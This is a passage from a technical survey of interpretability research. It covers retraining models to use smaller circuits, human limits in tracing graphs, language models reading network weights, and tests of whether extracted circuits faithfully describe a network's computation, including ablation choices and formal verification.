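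The factored model is an altered version of the original. Its weights apply to every input, while each circuit applies to one task. A trace has fewer steps, but the intermediate nodes read from and write to ordinary neurons and residual channels, which usually have no names, so a person still has to find out what each step means.

### Retraining a model to use a smaller circuit

Researchers usually find a circuit by searching for the few edges that matter, without changing the weights. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, August 2026) instead changes the model so that fewer edges are enough. The nodes in its graph are whole attention heads and MLP layers. GPT-2 Small has 2,041 edges in this graph, far fewer than in finer graphs of the same model, because all the heads in a layer share one input node.

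In each round, the method ranks the remaining edges by their estimated effect on the task and cuts the weakest 30%. Cutting an edge replaces its value with the one from a similar prompt that has a different right answer, so the model still receives realistic values. The method then trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, so that the model's output through the remaining edges matches the original output. It accepts the cut only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 percentage points and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise it undoes the cut and tries a cut half as large.

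Senthil Kumar tested four tasks on eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 task-model combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one from the best standard search, by a factor of about 8 on average. The same procedure without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the gain comes from changing the weights. The circuits ranged from 3 to 1,976 edges. For 19 of the smallest, he could test every subset of edges, and for 11 of them no smaller subset was enough.

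For one task, other researchers had already described a circuit in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete a sentence like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". The published circuit has 26 attention heads with known roles. A standard search returned 61 heads, including 25 from the published circuit, while condensation returned 24, including 17 from the published circuit. The heads that condensation dropped include three of the eight backup heads, which mainly take over when other heads fail. The smaller graph is easier to follow, but it leaves out some of the original model's redundancy.

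A condensed circuit describes the altered model on one task, for all prompts of the same form. Across all runs, it typically chose the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of new examples. Predictions of unrelated text got somewhat worse, with perplexity rising about 9% on a collection the procedure had not used. The edge count also leaves out everything inside the heads, the MLP layers and the adapter, so even with a three-edge circuit, a person could see which components pass information to one another but could not calculate the answer by hand.

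## How large and how dense a graph a person can follow

How hard a graph is to follow depends on its number of edges, the computation inside each node, and what the reader wants to find out.

Under a widely used definition from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), a model is simulatable if a person can step through every calculation behind an output in a reasonable time. Lipton did not say exactly how long a reasonable time is, but thought that human limits narrow it to within several orders of magnitude. No type of model meets this definition automatically, and a compact neural network can be easier to simulate than a deep decision tree.

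Lipton also pointed out that a model's size and the work it takes to run can differ. A decision tree with ten tests on every path has 1,024 leaves, but a person tracing one input makes only ten tests. A person tracing a dense network has no such shortcut, because a forward pass uses every neuron.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's definition, and keeps decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth. Only experiments with people can show where such a limit should be. In the existing experiments, people calculated a model's output, predicted whether a change to the input would change the output, or found a path between two nodes in a diagram. Some experiments counted correct yes-or-no answers, while *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, so percentages from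 different experiments are not directly comparable.

### Running a network on a worksheet

The most direct evidence on tracing comes from Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high-school education, and paid them $3.50 each. Each participant traced a decision tree, a logistic regression (in effect, a single neuron that outputs a probability) and a small neural network. The models gave yes-or-no answers on artificial data with two, three or five inputs.

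For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet with a blank for each product and each sum. The network's worksheet had one page per layer and labeled each neuron's value with a letter. In the printed example, the inputs are a = −85 and b = −17. The first neuron multiplies a by −2.42 and b by 0, then adds 0.84, which gives f = 206.54. The other two neurons in that layer give g = 16.42 and h = 0. The next three, j, k and l, are all 0, so the output neuron's value is just its bias, −4.78, and the answer is no.

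A footnote in the study describes the network as having one hidden layer of three neurons, but this worksheet shows two such layers. The worksheet is probably the better guide because participants worked from it. Its graph has 9 nodes (one for each input and neuron) and 18 edges, compared with 6 nodes and 9 edges for the network in the footnote.

After each model, participants saw a slightly different input and had to give the new answer. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. In the example, a changes to −89. This makes f and g larger, but their weights into the next layer are all zero or negative, and h stays at 0. So j, k and l also stay at 0 and the answer is still no, which a participant can work out without multiplying anything.

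Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried to answer correctly:

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

On the changed input, the result for the neural network is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The results on the original input also overstate how many participants worked out the output, because some correct answers were probably guesses. If everyone who got lost had a 50% chance of being right, only about 20% of participants worked out the network's output, compared with 27% for the regression and 54% for the tree.

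The regression needs at most five multiplications and the network in the printed worksheet needs 18, yet accuracy on the original input differed by only four percentage points, which could be chance. If most failures came from mistakes in single steps, participants should have done much worse on the network. Slack and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have understood the tasks for these two models. The results may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the worksheets as much as the length of the calculation. The study also used letters with no meaning, so it tested tracing without named quantities.

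### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues proposed measuring the difficulty of any model by the number of operations it performs on a given input. In a decision tree, each test takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the node is a leaf, and making the comparison. The leaf takes two. A path with five tests therefore takes 17 operations, and one with ten takes 32.

People needed more time as the number of operations rose. The networks took longest, in some cases more than 30 minutes. Accuracy on decision trees clearly fell as operations increased, but there was no clear trend within the regressions or within the networks.

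Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, so Slack and colleagues suggested that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations. But none of the trees or regressions had that many, partly because they would then have been too large to display. The failures could therefore be due to the number of operations or to something else about neural networks. The figure of 100 also includes operations such as looking up stored values, so it is not a count of steps on paper. The two-number network takes 22 steps by hand.

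### Finding a path through a diagram

A person who only wants to know how one node can affect another has to find a route through the edges, but doesn't need to do any arithmetic. Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, tested route-finding with 22 people who had a background in computer science. Each saw 42 diagrams of 25 to 175 nodes, with two, four or six edges per node. Participants had to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes and report how many nodes lay on it. They could answer "unsure", but could not use the mouse to highlight anything.

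With two edges per node, participants were wrong or unsure more than half the time in diagrams with 100 or more nodes. The same was true from 75 nodes with four edges per node, and from 50 nodes with six edges per node. In the densest diagrams with at least 75 nodes, about one answer in six was right, which is no better than guessing.

The number of nodes and crossing edges predicted difficulty better than path length did. This is a reason to remove irrelevant edges from a drawing even if the path of interest stays the same. Brain activity and pupil size indicated that mental effort rose with difficulty and then fell for the hardest diagrams, probably because people had given up.

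Even a small neural network can reach these densities. Four layers of ten neurons, with each neuron connected to every neuron in the next layer, have 40 nodes and 300 edges, or 7.5 edges per node. This is more than in any diagram in the experiment.

A graph can also be shown as a table of weights, where each cell holds the weight of the possible edge between its row's node and its column's node. Yoghourdjian and colleagues cite an experiment by Ghoniem and others on graphs with up to 100 nodes and 3,600 edges, in which tables worked better than diagrams for many tasks, but not for finding a path. It is easy to look up one connection in a table but hard to follow a sequence of them.

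There is little evidence about larger graphs. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 152 studies of people reading graph diagrams. Three-quarters used graphs with at most 100 nodes and 200 edges. Of the 24 studies with more than 500 nodes, 20 tested tools that let people explore parts of the graph.

### Names and visible parts

Names should make a graph easier to follow, but they also take effort to learn. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people lists of rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens. Some lists defined a new concept, such as a name for a combination of symptoms, and used it in later rules, much as later nodes in a graph depend on a named node. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a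 change to the situation would make it wrong.

New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did. In an earlier report of these experiments, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), each additional concept added about 8 seconds to response times in one setting and 5 in the other. People were also slower when a concept had a name than when the rules spelled it out each time, by about 15 seconds in the first setting and 12 in the second, though Lage and colleagues had expected them to be faster. Accuracy hardly changed.

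But every question was about a different alien, so participants had little chance to get used to a concept. Someone who traces a network many times has to learn the concept "largest input so far" only once. Lage and colleagues also mention work by Schmid and others in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes helped people answer faster. Names probably save effort when the reader already knows the concept or uses it often.

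In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants to study what happens when people can see a model's parts. The models predicted New York apartment prices as a weighted sum of two or eight properties, such as floor area. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions.

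People who saw the weights of the two-property model were best at predicting its output. Seeing the weights of the eight-property model did not help. In an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, people who saw these eight weights made the largest prediction errors, larger even than those of people who saw no weights. As a graph, the eight-property model has only 9 nodes and 8 edges.

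Seeing the weights also made people less likely to correct the model's mistakes. Two of the apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. The effect almost disappeared when a note pointed out that these apartments were unusual, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartments themselves. A readable graph can therefore help someone reproduce an output without helping them judge whether it is sensible.

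### Published graphs beside these limits

No study seems to have measured how well people trace a transformer circuit, so the only available yardsticks come from the experiments above. The last three rows of this table give the sizes from which more than half the attempts to find a path failed:

| Graph | What a node is | Nodes | Edges | Edges per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse transformer, closing a nested list | neuron, or channel or access to one | 7 | 4 | 0.6 |
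| Sparse transformer, closing a string | neuron, or channel or access to one | 12 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Two-number network | one number | 8 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Slack and colleagues' worksheet, two inputs | input or neuron | 9 | 18 | 2.0 |
| Pruned digit classifier | mostly one operation | 963 | 1,173 | 1.2 |
| ARC's 16-neuron network, ten numbers | one number at one step | 180 | 2,624 | 14.6 |
| Path-finding limit, sparse diagrams | point in a diagram | 100 | 200 | 2.0 |
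| Path-finding limit, medium density | point in a diagram | 75 | 300 | 4.0 |
| Path-finding limit, dense diagrams | point in a diagram | 50 | 300 | 6.0 |

The first four graphs are far below the limits. The digit classifier is sparser than any diagram in the experiment but has almost ten times as many nodes as the limit for sparse diagrams. ARC's trained network is too large and too dense.

This comparison is an inference, because the diagrams in the experiment differ from computational graphs. Their nodes had no names or fixed order, and participants had to search for a route. A person tracing a forward pass can work through the layers in order, and software can highlight the edges into the current node, which should make larger graphs manageable. But the person also has to use every edge into each node and do the arithmetic correctly, whereas someone searching for a route can ignore most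 edges. Someone who makes an error in 1% of steps (an invented figure) has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one, and almost no chance of getting through 963.

The edge counts for the two transformer circuits also leave out some links that a person tracing them has to follow. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes but only 9 edges, and connecting 12 nodes takes at least 11. The count is probably low because the link between writing to a residual channel and reading from it is not a weight, so it does not count as an edge. Attention also links positions in the text without a fixed weight for each pair.

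### Fewer nodes or simpler nodes

We can make almost any graph smaller by merging nodes, but each remaining node then does more and is harder to explain. Splitting nodes has the opposite effect. Take a graph that decides whether an odd number of its eight inputs are 1. We can draw it in three ways:

| Version | Nodes, including inputs | Edges | What the reader has to know about a node |
|---|---|---|---|
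| One large node | 9 | 8 | a table with 256 rows |
| Seven nodes for "exactly one of these two" | 15 | 14 | a table with 4 rows |
| McCulloch and Pitts's neurons, three for each of the seven | 29 | 42 | a threshold and the signs of its inputs |

The middle version is a good compromise for someone who has to work from tables. It has nearly twice as many edges as the smallest version, but all seven nodes follow the same four-row table, so the reader has only one table to learn. Splitting the nodes further triples the number of edges and makes each node only slightly simpler.

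Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, describe this trade-off formally, building on the string diagrams of Tull and colleagues. They measure the length of an explanation as the sum of three costs:

$$\text{wiring} + \text{components} + \text{relating the components to human concepts}$$

The wiring term is the length of a description of how the parts connect, and the component term is the length of a description of what each part computes. Gauderis and colleagues look for the explanation with the lowest total among those that meet a required level of faithfulness. Splitting a node improves the explanation only if it shortens these two descriptions combined by at least as much as it adds to the third term.

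The third factor can reverse the ranking in the example. A reader who knows what an odd number is doesn't need the 256-row table, because the phrase "odd number of ones" describes it completely. For that reader, the version with one large node is easiest to follow. If the 256 answers followed no pattern, the reader would need the table.

Gauderis and colleagues warn that an exponentially large diagram would be useless even if every part were simple, because the reader could not combine all the interactions. They expect that networks can usually avoid this. Their argument relies on a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into parts with only a few inputs each, and that the number of parts grows only polynomially. This rules out exponential growth, but a polynomial number of parts can still be too many for a person to follow. If the number of parts grew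 with the square of the number of inputs, an image of 784 pixels would need more than 600,000 parts.

The three-part sum also doesn't give a person's limit. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard measures of description length assume a reader with unlimited computing power. A person may find 200 simple nodes harder to follow than 20 complicated ones, even if the two descriptions are equally long.

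### Showing part of the graph at a time

Software can avoid some of this trade-off by keeping a detailed graph and displaying only part of it. For example, it can fold related nodes into a group that the reader can open, as Ameisen and colleagues do by hand to fit an attribution graph on a page. If a graph of 100 nodes consists of ten groups of ten, a reader who opens one group at a time sees at most 19 items at once. A group of features for "ends in 6" contains several numbers, so the reader can follow the argument from the groups alone but has to open them to do the arithmetic.

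A diagram can also show only the nodes that affect one output, as in the digit classifier with a separate diagram for each digit. A reader can then see, for example, what raises the score for a 7, but still has to compare the scores from all ten diagrams to find out which digit the network will choose.

Showing one input at a time can remove even more of the graph. In the worksheet with a = −85 and b = −17, the second hidden layer is all zeros, so the output depends only on a bias and the diagram could be a single node. This saves work only if a computer has already done the forward pass and the person is checking a trace instead of making one. A different input may also need a different diagram.

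### When the reader is a language model

A language model can take in far more numbers than a person can. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell which game a small network played from its 17,253 raw weights, without any tools. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) replied that a person could do the same with a simple picture. Each weight in the first layer belongs to a known square of the game board and a labelled kind of object. Colouring the squares by the size of their weights shows, for example, the paddle's row in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man. A person can name the game this way without tracing anything beyond the first layer.

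Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, made the task harder by leaving out such labels. He gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 numbers for each network, again without tools. The model was good at local arithmetic. It estimated that one network had received about three training updates, and the correct number was three. In another network, trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection, it found that the output weights divided the ten classes into vehicles and animals.

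The names the model gave to individual classes were much less reliable. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, the model still found the two groups but named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, and its interpretations of all nine pairs were wrong. It also mistook a classifier of satellite images for a classifier of animal photos. A feature that was most active on trees favoured one output, which the model called "frog".

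Across sessions, the model reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the middle. In one case, it drew a conclusion about the shape of animals from 10 of 78 hidden neurons, and the pattern did not hold for all 78. Ahmed ran most of the tests only once. The study found no evidence of tracing, but it did not test tracing directly, because Ahmed never asked the model to calculate an output from a given input.

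In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read weights and predict the outputs of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters. When the model had to calculate a whole MLP block in one pass, its accuracy stopped improving at 45%. A classifier could reach 45.1% from the block's input alone, without the MLP's weights, so they concluded that the model had learned this shortcut. They then divided the calculation into five passes, one for each multiplication by a weight matrix, and used ordinary code for the nonlinear steps. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%.

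The five-pass procedure resembles Slack and colleagues' worksheet, which also presents one layer at a time and keeps the intermediate values. The procedure seems to have helped the language model much more than the worksheet helped people, although the two experiments used different networks and the model had special training.

A language model can also turn a sparse network into a shorter form for a person to read. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) started with a Breakout network whose weights Astra had written directly, without training. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. They separately asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the network into Python. Both models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Each took six minutes or less, and both programs chose the same move as the network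 in all 49,189 game positions tested.

A person would have trouble following 815 edges, but the programs' strategy is short. Two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle towards that column. Neither program uses the positions of the bricks, because the network doesn't use them either. The reader can follow these steps without looking at the weights and check the translation by comparing the program's moves with the network's.

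This network was easy to translate because Astra had planned it as a set of rules. Goworek and colleagues also trained networks in the usual way on three games of their own and asked Astra to describe them from the weights alone. It recovered where things were on the board but missed most of the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes, but its description had the player catching a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand still to hit it.

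## Testing whether a small graph describes the network's own computation

Astra's description of the Whac-A-Mole network read well but gave the wrong rule for hitting a mole, and nothing in its wording revealed the error. A small graph can also be wrong about how a network computes its answers, even if it gives the same answers and its nodes have sensible names, which is the usual evidence for it. Two different calculations can give the same answers, and a name can fit a node that the network never uses. Researchers therefore change values inside the network and check whether the output responds as the graph predicts.

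### Three tests on a network that adds

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain their method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. Suppose that such a network works out the total twice, once in two steps and once directly, and outputs the larger result. (A ReLU network can do this, since max(M, B) = M + ReLU(B − M).) Each node is one number:

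| Node | Named quantity | Formula | Input 1, 2, 3 | Input 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | sum of the first two digits | x + y | 3 | 9 |
| M | total in two steps | S + z | 6 | 15 |
| B | total calculated directly | x + y + z | 6 | 15 |
| output | larger total | max(M, B) | 6 | 15 |

The two totals are always equal. Someone who had found only S and M could draw a graph that only adds x and y, then z. That graph would give the right answer on all 1,000 possible inputs.

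A sufficiency test keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. For the input 1, 2, 3, setting B to zero leaves M at 6, and the larger of 6 and 0 is still 6, so the circuit passes. This test compares only answers, as does the match accuracy that Huang and colleagues required of their extracted programs.

A necessity test ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the network. With S and M set to zero, the network outputs B, which is also 6, so the circuit fails this test even though it is sufficient. In real networks too, later parts can partly make up for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies with the input (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*). The result of an ablation therefore depends on both the missing part and how everything after it responds.

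An interchange intervention checks whether S really means "sum of the first two digits", which neither earlier test does. We run the network on one input, but give one node the value it has on another input. For example, we can run the network on 1, 2, 3 and copy S from 4, 5, 6. If S is that sum, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. When we do this, S becomes 9, M becomes 12, B stays at 6, and the output is 12, as predicted.

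Copying in the other direction fails. With the input 4, 5, 6 and S copied from 1, 2, 3, the name of S implies an output of 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. M does become 9, but B is still 15, so the network outputs 15. Over all possible pairs of inputs, the prediction is right only about 53% of the time. The graph lacks a second route to the answer, and once we add B and the maximum to it, every prediction is right.

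Geiger and colleagues require a match for every pair of inputs a and a′:

$$C_{S\leftarrow a'}(a) = N_{S\leftarrow a'}(a)$$

Here C is the graph's prediction, N is the network's output, and the subscript means S takes the value it has on a′. If this holds for every named intermediate node, the graph is a causal abstraction of the network. A dense network can have a causal abstraction with few edges, because the graph only has to include dependencies that affect the named quantities.

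Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks that compare two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", and decide whether one implies or contradicts the other. A tree-shaped algorithm produced the correct answers by comparing matching phrases and combining the results, so the researchers knew which intermediate quantities to look for. A transformer that got 88% of the answers right followed part of this structure, while a recurrent network that got 46% right showed no sign of it.

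When several nodes jointly hold one quantity, a test has to copy their values together. In the network that compares two numbers, A₁ and B₁ jointly hold the first number, x₀. Suppose the input is (3, 1) and we copy values from a run whose input begins with −4. Copying both nodes gives logits of 5 and −5, which are correct for comparing −4 with 1. Copying only A₁ gives 1 and −1, as if the first number had been 0. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a more general version of the test for quantities spread over several variables in a network.

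### Zero, average or a random value

Ablation requires a replacement value, and the choice can reverse the verdict. In the adding network, the average total over all inputs is 13.5. Replacing one of the two totals with zero, with this average, or with its value on a randomly chosen input gives these results:

| Replacement value | Correct answers with B replaced (sufficiency) | Correct answers with S and M replaced (necessity) |
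|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| Value from a random input | 53% | 53% |

Under zero ablation, the circuit of S and M is sufficient but unnecessary. When the replacement is the average or a random value instead, the circuit is insufficient, and removing it does a lot of damage. Zero looks harmless here only because no total is negative, so a maximum ignores it. No three digits can total 13.5, the average. A random value does occur in normal use, but pairing it with a B from a different input produces a combination that never occurs.

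No replacement is neutral, and someone who reports that a circuit is sufficient has to say under which ablation.

### Circuits that the model did not use

In 2026 a participant in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiments of Gao and colleagues, who had trained transformers with mostly zero weights and then pruned them to a small circuit for each task. The results are in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. The new models had two layers and were trained on simple stories instead of code. In one task, the model had to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she".

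The main finding mostly held up. At equal loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of the three tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks. The circuits also looked interpretable, but when the author checked whether they described what the models were doing, he or she found four kinds of failure.

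One check used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to continue a sentence about a male name with "is" and one about a female name with "when", as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so a circuit for the nonsense task was at least harder to find.

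In a hypothetical model with 10,000 nodes, a search could choose a 30-node circuit in more than 10⁸⁷ ways. In ARC's surprise accounting, specifying one of these choices would take about 290 bits, while stating the nonsense rule would take only a few dozen. A circuit that reproduces such a simple behaviour may therefore succeed because of the search, and not because of anything the model learned.

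The author also compared values in the pruned and original models. In the original model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit for pronouns has no nodes for queries or keys, so the same head attends equally to every token. The head still works because the values it copies are large for names and tiny for all other words. Anyone tracing this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name, but finding it is a large part of what the head does in the original model.

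Pruning had changed the meaning of some nodes. One was negative on female names after pruning, but in the original model it was positive on male names. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the original its value at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question or a statement. The labels for these nodes were accurate only for the pruned model.

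The last check used new prompts. The task was to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person. In all the prompts used for pruning, the two names had opposite genders, so two rules gave the right answer:

| Prompt | Gender of the first name | Opposite gender to the second name |
|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged … | him (correct) | him (correct) |
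| when leo went to the shop, alex urged … | him (correct) | her (wrong) |

The author ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. All 77 passed a sufficiency test on the original prompts, but many followed only the second rule and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender. The model itself was right on 81% of those same-gender prompts, so it must have been using the first name.

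The author blames the pruning method and says that the results are little evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile. They are also limited evidence about Gao and colleagues' published circuits, because Gao and colleagues replaced removed nodes with their averages, while the replication used zero. The author chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. Using averages would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter on the post reported that zero ablation generally did not give smaller circuits in their own group's experiments. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit also correctly predicted two of the unpruned model's mistakes, which would be an odd coincidence if the circuit were only an artifact of pruning.

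### How removing nodes can help a circuit

Part of the trouble comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its spread. In the whole model, many nodes may each add a little to the score of the right answer. A small circuit keeps only a few of them, but it also removes most of everything else, so the spread shrinks and the division magnifies what is left. With invented numbers:

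| | Signal for the right answer | Divisor | Signal after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Small circuit | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Small circuit, original divisor | 0.4 | 10 | 0.04 |

This circuit contains a tenth of the signal but is more confident than the whole model. To prevent this, the author saved the divisors from a run of the original model and used them in the pruned one. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On the task with two names, the change improved a larger model's circuits on same-gender prompts but made a smaller model's circuits worse, so the divisor is not the only problem. The author had tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task, so the difference between the models may partly be luck.

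The effects of removed nodes can also cancel out. Suppose a node in the circuit adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and two nodes outside it add 5 and −5. Ablating both outside nodes leaves the score at 2, so neither seems to matter. Ablating only one changes the score to −3 or 7. A commenter who works on a related method reported seeing this in very large graphs, where a search can pick nodes to remove whose effects cancel to produce the right answer.

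The commenter proposes ablating a subset of the outside nodes instead of all of them at once. The subset can be random, or an adversary can search for the one that does the most damage. The circuit passes only if it still works. In the example, an adversary would remove the node that adds 5 and leave the other in place. A very strong adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on a single input, so the commenter's group makes the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs.

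Attribution graphs, the graphs of learned features that Ameisen and colleagues build for one prompt at a time, may be less exposed to this problem. The replication offers this as an expectation still to be checked, based on the fact that their pruning does not directly minimise the error on a task. They have a different weakness, which *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines using a small logical network whose true steps are known. These graphs rely on a kind of transcoder in which a feature can write to several later layers, so the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same result. For example, a network might compute "a and b" in one layer and combine the result with c in the next. A single feature, ReLU(a + b + c − 2), detects all three at once and can write straight to the later layer. The graph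 would then give the correct answer but omit the intermediate result.

### More than one circuit for the same network

Better tests don't always leave a single winner. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six intermediate nodes. The output is 1 if an odd number of the nodes are 1:

| Node | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
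|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | 1 if x₁ ≠ x₂ | 1 if x₁ ≠ x₂ | 0 |

Nodes v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output is always x₂. v₁ alone is a sufficient circuit. So are v₂ and v₄ together, because combining x₁ with "x₁ differs from x₂" gives x₂ again. Of the 64 possible sets of nodes, 16 reproduce the output on every input when we set the remaining nodes to zero. Five of these have no superfluous nodes: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅.

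Interchange interventions cannot distinguish between the 16 circuits. The nodes outside any of these circuits always cancel, so the full network responds to a change inside the circuit exactly as the circuit predicts. Someone who found v₁ would say that the network copies x₂, and someone who found v₂ and v₄ would say that it compares the inputs and then undoes the comparison. Both explanations pass the sufficiency, necessity and interchange tests but fail the adversarial test, because ablating v₃ alone changes the output. Only circuits that contain all of v₁ to v₅ pass the adversarial test, which leaves a graph nearly as large as the original.

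Trained networks can also fit more than one explanation. Méloux and others examined this in 2025 by enumerating circuits and interpretations in tiny networks. According to Sun and Toneva's summary, one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits, so starting from either a circuit or a candidate algorithm does not lead to a unique explanation.

Whether two networks seem to share a circuit can depend on how they are compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They extracted circuits from a dense network and from one with 75% of its weights at zero, then listed the ten most-connected attention heads in each. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided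 by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten.

Almost all of this overlap came from ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the program put tied heads in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same low numbers in both networks, even though head numbers are as arbitrary as neuron numbers. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, about half a head.

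Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, against 0.155 for groups chosen at random in proportion to their scores. Repeating the extraction on a single network gave 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the random baseline of 0.75 to 0.77. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the extraction rule, the treatment of ties and a random baseline with every circuit.

### Different levels of description

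One reply is that several descriptions of a network can all be right if they describe it at different levels. "It adds three digits" and "it adds two digits and then the third" are both true of the adding network's route through S, but the second is more detailed. Hu and colleagues argue that a higher-level explanation may stay the same while the individual components change. If so, two circuits with no heads in common could still carry out the same algorithm.

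Sun and Toneva developed a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without specifying the algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing only nodes outside its circuit. Then they compare the networks' internal values, allowing for any linear transformation between them. If two networks use the same algorithm, a variant of one should resemble the other about as closely as it resembles the network it was made from. The test gives a score from 0 to 1.

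One test used 100 variants of each of six hand-coded networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Networks that sort the numbers in different ways had an average score of 0.43 with one another, but 0.01 with networks that count. On the task of completing "Tom gave a book to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found a different circuit in each family. The method starts from a circuit, so a faulty circuit would produce faulty variants.

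Competing explanations can't always be reconciled by saying that they describe different levels. The two rules for choosing a pronoun are on the same level and give opposite answers when both people have the same gender, so at most one can describe what the model does there. In the six-node example, the competing explanations give the same output for every input. The shorter one is enough for predicting the output, but finding out what happens if v₂ breaks requires the whole network.

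Some claims about circuits also pass a more demanding test, which checks predictions about what will stay the same as well as what will change. Sheng and Fu studied proofs that combine two rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r" from p and q. They ablated the nodes that were in the circuit for the combined proof but not in the circuits for the separate rules. In the sparse network, accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. These nodes evidently contribute something specific to combining rules, although the test does not show how.

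### Circuits that come with a proof

All of the tests so far try a limited number of inputs and replacement values. Hadad and colleagues replaced this sampling with proof. They use a verifier, a program that can calculate guaranteed limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. To compare a circuit with its network, they join the two into one larger network with shared inputs and ask the verifier whether the difference between their logits can ever exceed a tolerance δ:

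$$|f_{\text{circuit}}(z) - f_{\text{network}}(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region}$$

The region contains every image that differs only slightly from one of the chosen examples. For comparison, they also found circuits in the usual way, by checking the difference only on sample images. The removed nodes were set to zero in both cases. A node is a neuron in the handwritten-digit network and a filter (a small table of weights applied across the whole image) in the others:

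| Image collection | Average size, samples only | Average size, with proof | Sample-based circuits that hold across the region |
|---|---|---|---|
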